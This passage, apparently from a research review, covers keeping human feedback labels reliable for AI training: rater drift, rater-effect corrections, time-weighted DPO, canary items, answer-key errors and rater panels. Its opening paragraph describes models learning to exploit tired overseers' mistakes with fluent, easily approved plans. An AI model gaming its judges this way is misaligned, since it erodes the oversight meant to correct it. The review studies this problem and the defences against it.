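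*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how such a shift could reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If the developer treats those approvals as evidence of success, the next model produces more plans of that kind, and overseers scrutinize them even less. Each step is plausible, and models do learn to exploit their judges' mistakes. But nobody has yet followed the same overseers and a model through several rounds to see whether the whole loop occurs.

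### Correcting labels after people have given them

Statistical corrections are cheaper than collecting the labels again. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, borrowed a method from educational testing and applied it to 6,312 ratings from the project by Stiennon and colleagues. Fifteen people had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The method models the log-odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1 as

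θ − δ − ρ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, δ the strictness of the criterion, ρ the severity of the rater and τ how reluctant that rater is to move up to score k.

T5, a model trained without human feedback, ranked first among the AI systems on the raw averages. After the correction for differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above it. Those differences were large enough to change which model came first, although there is no answer key to confirm that the corrected order is right.

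The method requires raters to score some of the same outputs. If one group scores only old outputs and another only new ones, the method can't distinguish harsher raters from worse outputs. The formula also gives each rater a single severity, so someone who was lenient in March and harsh in June would appear moderate throughout. Estimating severity separately for each month would fix this, but raters would need to score more outputs in common every month.

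In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) instead give older labels less weight in DPO. If a label's weight fell by 10% a week, one from ten weeks ago would count for 35% as much as a new one. In tests with simulated drift, the method did much better than training that ignored time, and it did no worse when preferences were stable. It is the right correction when people's wishes have changed and the developer wants to follow them. If the judges have become careless, it gives more weight to the worse labels, and the developer can't tell from the dates alone which has happened.

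### Hidden repeats and known answers

Hidden repeats add little work and need no answer key, but a small number of them can miss real drift. In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, the second annotator changed only two of the 80 repeats to "annoying" and none the other way, which is not evidence of drift. Yet the share of 2026 examples that this annotator called annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on different days. The rise may be due to chance, but 80 repeats were too few to rule out a real shift of that size.

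Developers can also use items with known answers to learn which of two conflicting labels was better. They mix sound outputs and outputs with planted faults into the normal work, then calculate how often each judge catches a fault and how often each flags a sound output. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted faults canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the tests instead of the job.

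Known-answer items can test judges only on faults that somebody has already found. In both columns of the table below, a hypothetical judge catches 90% of familiar faults and 20% of unfamiliar ones. The second column shows the results after the developer has trained the model to avoid familiar faults.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar faults | 60 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar faults | 40 | 40 |
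| Catch rate on known-answer items | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate on all faults | 62% | 34% |
| Faults missed | 38 | 33 |

The model has improved, and slightly fewer faults get past the judge. But the judge now misses two thirds of the faults the model still makes, and still scores 90% on the test. New test items therefore have to come from faults discovered later, through users' complaints, failed programs or long expert investigations. These items are expensive and will always lag behind the model.

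### Feedback and the errors in the answer key

Feedback on individual judgments has the best experimental support of any remedy, at least for readers guessing whether a machine wrote a text. Stiennon and colleagues gave new labellers this feedback by telling them, immediately after some practice comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers showed labellers cases where they had disagreed with others.

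By the end, labellers agreed with the researchers on one set of summaries 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because the project didn't assign it at random and also dismissed its weakest workers.

When an answer key contains mistakes, feedback teaches those too. Suppose that a judge on a yes-or-no task is right 95% of the time and the key is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The judge matches the key on

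0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of items. If feedback then trains the judge to reproduce the key perfectly, the measured score rises from 86% to 100%, while true accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. The developer would see a successful training programme.

A judge's objections can help find such errors, so judges should be able to dispute the key without losing pay. A second group of experts could write a separate key used only for testing, not for feedback. If judges improved on the first key but not the second, that would suggest they were learning one group's habits. Discussion alone is a weaker safeguard because people can talk each other into the same mistake, so it is hard to tell how much of the OpenAI researchers' roughly 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed reflects accuracy.

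### Rotation, mixed panels and fresh raters

Rotation and breaks are easy to arrange, but there is little evidence that they improve labels. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, as well as sharing long or risky tasks between people, but they don't test these measures. In the photograph-sorting records that Mou and colleagues examined, large drops in accuracy were so rare that rotating everyone after 100 photographs would have helped fewer than 1% of the workers and needlessly interrupted the rest. Judges of long answers or dangerous commands may tire much sooner, so a developer could randomise the length of shifts and measure the effect using items whose correct answers are known.

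Rotation also has drawbacks. Scorers of American admissions essays were less accurate when more days had passed since their last session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that people who move between moderating distressing content and ranking chatbot answers might carry the strain from one task to the other. If so, rotation would spread its effects to more of the data.

The evidence for panels is better, but they multiply the cost of labelling. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common verdict of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have reached 81% if each labeller had agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and their errors had been independent. Part of the shortfall probably came from errors that labellers shared, and some comparisons may have been too close for any vote to settle. The project usually bought one label per comparison,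 because labelling one pair three times cost as much as labelling three pairs once.

Who sits on the panel can matter more than how many people do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula in which n people in a group, with a correlation of ρ between their judgements, make the whole sample less informative by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so the raters provide as much information as about 48 independent people. Splitting the same raters into 50 groups of 20 would raise that to about 345. The correlation is a guess, since nobody has measured it among RLHF raters. More groups can't remove a shift that affects all of them, but a developer who spreads work across employers and regions can at least see whether the labels from different groups change together.

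The Chatbot Arena votes suggest that bringing in new raters would not restore the original standard, since people who joined later already held the higher standard when they started. Experienced voters were even harsher. Within a given month, votes by people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad", though people who keep voting may have been harsher from the start.

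Newcomers are more useful for comparison than as replacements. A developer could recruit a small group for every batch and give them the same anchor pairs as the veterans on the same day. If both groups disagreed with the original labels, the cause would probably be the instructions or people's experience with AI outside the job, but if only the veterans disagreed, practice at the job would be the more likely cause. The developer would have to include newcomers who fail the entry test, because a test that admits only people who agree with the current labels would make the two groups look alike.
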